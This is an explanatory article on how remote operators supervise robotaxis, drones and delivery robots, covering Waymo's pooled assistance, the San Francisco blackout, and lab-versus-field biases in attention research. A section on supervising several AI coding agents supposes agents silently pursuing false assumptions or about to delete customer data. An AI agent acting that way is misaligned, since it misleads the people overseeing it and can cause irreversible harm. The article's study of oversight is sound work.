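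According to Waymo's letter, about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time, which is roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo treats the actual ratio as confidential, and this one is approximate because some vehicles will be parked or charging. The number of trips is more informative. Having 70 people on duty around the clock amounts to 11,760 hours of work weekly, and Waymo provides about 400,000 trips each week, so each trip can take up at most 106 seconds of their time on average.

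When a Waymo vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to an available agent certified for that kind of problem. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, the vehicle's software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent becomes available again. This usually takes seconds. Nobody continuously watches a vehicle or group of vehicles. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, and software reassigns an agent's work when the agent logs out for a break.

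Other companies have similar arrangements. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but connect only to the vehicles software assigns them. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis and step in when a vehicle sends a request for help. When its staff have too much work, Zoox can bring in more people, move sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. In China, by contrast, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis but have since relaxed the rule, according to a post quoted by Human Progress.

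Pooling greatly reduces the harm one absorbed agent can do. If a Waymo agent spends four minutes on a difficult vehicle, the other 69 agents can still answer requests. If each agent were assigned 43 vehicles, the other 42 vehicles would have nobody to help them during that time. But pooled agents are always dealing with an unfamiliar vehicle. Crandall's operators lost time in this way even though they knew the maze and had only eight robots.

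Agents can also make mistakes about the vehicle they are looking at. In Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped and sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The agent had not neglected another vehicle, so an alarm about other vehicles would not have prevented the mistake. Waymo measures agents' accuracy and also their handling time, which discourages lingering but could encourage hasty answers.

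### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

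Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon but caused no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some vehicles waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the vehicle ended up driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

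The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the event, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals and an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes. The telephone line for emergency services had its own backlog. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

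A backlog like this can develop even if everyone divides their attention perfectly. Suppose any of 70 people can take any request, and a request takes 30 seconds on average. If requests arrive at random and keep them busy 95% of the time, the average wait is only about five seconds, because somebody is always about to finish. But if requests arrive 10% faster than the team can answer them, the wait grows by six seconds every minute. After 20 minutes, the wait has passed two minutes, and after 55 it reaches five and a half.

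Lingering on one request makes a backlog worse, but only slightly in a pool this large. If 100 vehicles are waiting, a needless minute on one request delays each of them by less than a second, or about 86 seconds in total. The same minute would add five minutes of total delay for a single operator with five vehicles waiting.

Fleet managers can also notice a problem late. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals so it can react sooner. This suggests that someone could have acted before 5:55 p.m., but it doesn't show that anyone was fixated on something else. Waymo had already begun recalling some vehicles at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

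Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which people freed them mattered. An agent who sees one vehicle at a time may free one that still has nowhere to go. Experiments with separate robots would hardly reveal this weakness in the pool. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors that it had created a form of triage to prioritize problems.

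More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Police blamed a different cause in this case, a system malfunction, AP reported, though investigators were still looking for the cause the next day (Reuters, 2026). One passenger saw a message promising staff within five minutes, but nobody came. When a shared system fails, vehicles can be stranded however well operators attend to them.

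### Drones and delivery robots

For drones, the person in charge usually stays responsible for all the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally allows a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, but grants exceptions. Its *Certificate of Waiver* for the delivery company Zipline lets one pilot be in command of several drones beyond the pilot's sight, and a similar waiver covers several drones flown by Wing.

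| Operator | Drones per pilot | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas police, using Skydio drones | 4 | Maximum in the air at once |
| Sunflower Labs, security drones | 6 | Maximum in the air at once |
| Zipline, deliveries | 100 | Ratio listed among its approvals |

The Las Vegas figure comes from *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an article by Player and Stoltz, two of Skydio's regulatory staff. Zipline's figure comes from its own slides (Zipline, 2026). An approved maximum does not show how many drones a pilot supervises on a normal day. The ratio also depends on whether the company counts drones in the air or installed systems. According to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, six Sunflower drones in the air can serve at least 18 installed systems, because each drone flies at most eight hours a day.

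A police pilot with four drones works under the conditions closest to those in the experiments. Following a suspect by video is absorbing, and the pilot remains responsible for the other three drones. When Porat and colleagues gave operators three drones and missions of this kind, most gave up before the end. The FAA's main concern in approving Skydio's operations was the pilot's workload, according to DroneXL (2026), but the announcement did not include the specific conditions of the waivers. It would be important to know whether a pilot must land the other drones, or hand them to a colleague, before concentrating on one.

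A hundred delivery drones that follow fixed routes and handle most problems themselves may be easier to supervise than four police drones. As Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul came to need less help, the number each operator supervises rose from two or three to more than 20, according to Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Over the same period, interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original rate.

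If each robot makes as many deliveries per hour as before, 20 robots now need about as many interventions as two or three did at the start, so the operator is no busier. But while the operator helps one robot, the other 19 are unsupervised, and together they are about as likely to need help as 2.4 of the original robots. At the start, only one or two others were unsupervised, so problems are now somewhat more likely to overlap, even though each robot is far more reliable.

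### How to spot tunneling in a real fleet

A late response could mean that every operator was busy, that nobody had noticed the request, or that the responsible operator had noticed it but stayed with another task. Company logs could distinguish these causes if they recorded when each request arrived, who was responsible for it, when it appeared on that operator's screen, when they first opened it, and what each operator was doing in the meantime.

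If every qualified person was handling something at least as urgent, the delay came from a backlog. If someone was free, the request may have been overlooked or badly assigned. Tunneling is a plausible explanation only if the responsible person stayed with a unit that could have waited while a more urgent one went without help. Gaze recordings would help show whether that person had looked at the more urgent request.

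Some of this information already exists. May Mobility's letter states that the company records its remote staff's screens throughout their shifts, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve a request. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. Aurora's recordings start when a specialist opens the assistance tool, so they may not show how long a truck waited beforehand. A log of completed sessions can also miss requests that nobody opened, which are the most serious form of neglect.

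The published accounts of the incidents in San Francisco, Wuhan and Austin do not show an operator neglecting one vehicle while absorbed in another, but they might not have revealed it if it had happened. Waymo keeps its detailed incident logs confidential, and it declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

### Supervising several AI agents

A person supervising several AI agents can also stay too long with one. For example, a developer might spend half an hour helping one coding agent with a difficult bug while another waits for permission to continue. But delays have different consequences here than in a vehicle fleet, so the delays measured with drones and robots are a poor guide to how developers behave or how much their delays matter.

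An agent that has stopped to ask a question can often wait safely. Losing 20 minutes of its work may be acceptable if the developer uses that time to finish a difficult line of thought. By Wickens's definition, staying with one agent is therefore less often a mistake than staying with one drone. It is a mistake if the waiting agent is holding up several others, or if another agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting customer data.

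An agent that keeps working on a false assumption is more dangerous than one that has stopped, because it may produce plausible results and raise no alarm. The developer has to read its output to discover the error, and everything built on it may need redoing. This resembles the robot experiment in which software reported only half the failures, but there a stuck robot looked stuck on the video. A list of agents marked "running", "waiting" and "finished" would draw attention to the waiting ones and could lead the developer to neglect the one working on a false assumption.

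Text also makes switching harder. An operator can notice a moving gauge at the side of a screen, but a developer has to read a sentence to find out that it is wrong. After switching, the developer may need minutes to work out what an agent has done and why, whereas robot operators lost only a second or two. Switching infrequently could therefore be sensible, and a tool that often interrupted developers might do more harm than good.

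The small user study of *AgentGUI* does not establish how quickly people notice trouble. A direct test would give developers several real tasks, make one agent stall and another pursue a subtly wrong approach, and time how long each went unnoticed. It should also measure how much work was lost, since a slow response to the stalled agent might waste little.

### Which way does the laboratory mislead?

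Experiments differ from daily work in ways that push their results in opposite directions:

| In most experiments | In service | Likely bias in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One person has every unit | Robotaxi requests often go to a shared pool | Too much neglect |
| Participants practice briefly | Staff train for weeks and repeat the work daily | Too much neglect |
| Sessions last minutes or about an hour | Shifts last roughly 8 to 12 hours | Too few lapses from boredom and fatigue |
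| A failure occurs every few minutes | A reliable unit may run for hours without one | Too few missed failures |
| Failures often coincide with absorbing work | They coincide by chance | Harmful overlaps look too common |
| Mistakes cost points or small prizes | Mistakes can injure people | Unclear |

The lack of colleagues in the experiments matters most for robotaxis, where 70 people may share thousands of vehicles. Testing one operator with eight vehicles exaggerates the harm from one person's tunneling and misses surges in work that overwhelm the whole team. The experiments roughly match the working conditions of a pilot who supervises four drones alone.

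Practice should make operators faster, but it may not stop them from staying to finish a task they have begun. Motional's staff train for about 60 days, while participants in the fire-fighting simulation improved after meeting each situation just once. Those participants still stayed with a situation because they had nearly finished it. Months of successful rescues could also teach an operator that the other units are usually fine. Even if that is a reasonable expectation, it would leave the operator unprepared when several fail at once.

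Long shifts add problems that a one-hour experiment or an eight-minute mission cannot reveal. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. Tired staff could be slower to leave a difficult case, or could stop attending properly to any case. These problems would need different remedies.

The frequency of failures affects both how often operators check their displays and how well alarms work. In the early Illinois experiments, a gauge failed about once every six to nine minutes, so pilots had good reason to keep checking. Operators who expect almost nothing to go wrong will look less often and depend more on alarms. But when faults are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, and operators respond more slowly. An alarm that works well in a simulator could therefore be less effective in service, where operators need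 it more.

Real danger could reduce attentional tunneling or worsen it, because it gives an operator a stronger reason to check the other units but also a stronger reason to stay with a vehicle that has a frightened passenger inside. The points and small prizes used in simulator studies cannot reproduce that conflict.

Differences between two designs are more likely to hold outside the simulator than the response times themselves. If inexperience slows everyone by three seconds, the difference between people with an alarm and people without one stays the same. The comparison becomes unreliable when the real setting affects one design more than the other, for example by causing many false alarms. Researchers could test whether a difference holds by switching on a new alarm for randomly chosen shifts in a working fleet and comparing how long units wait, with a colleague ready to take over if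 the trial makes things worse.
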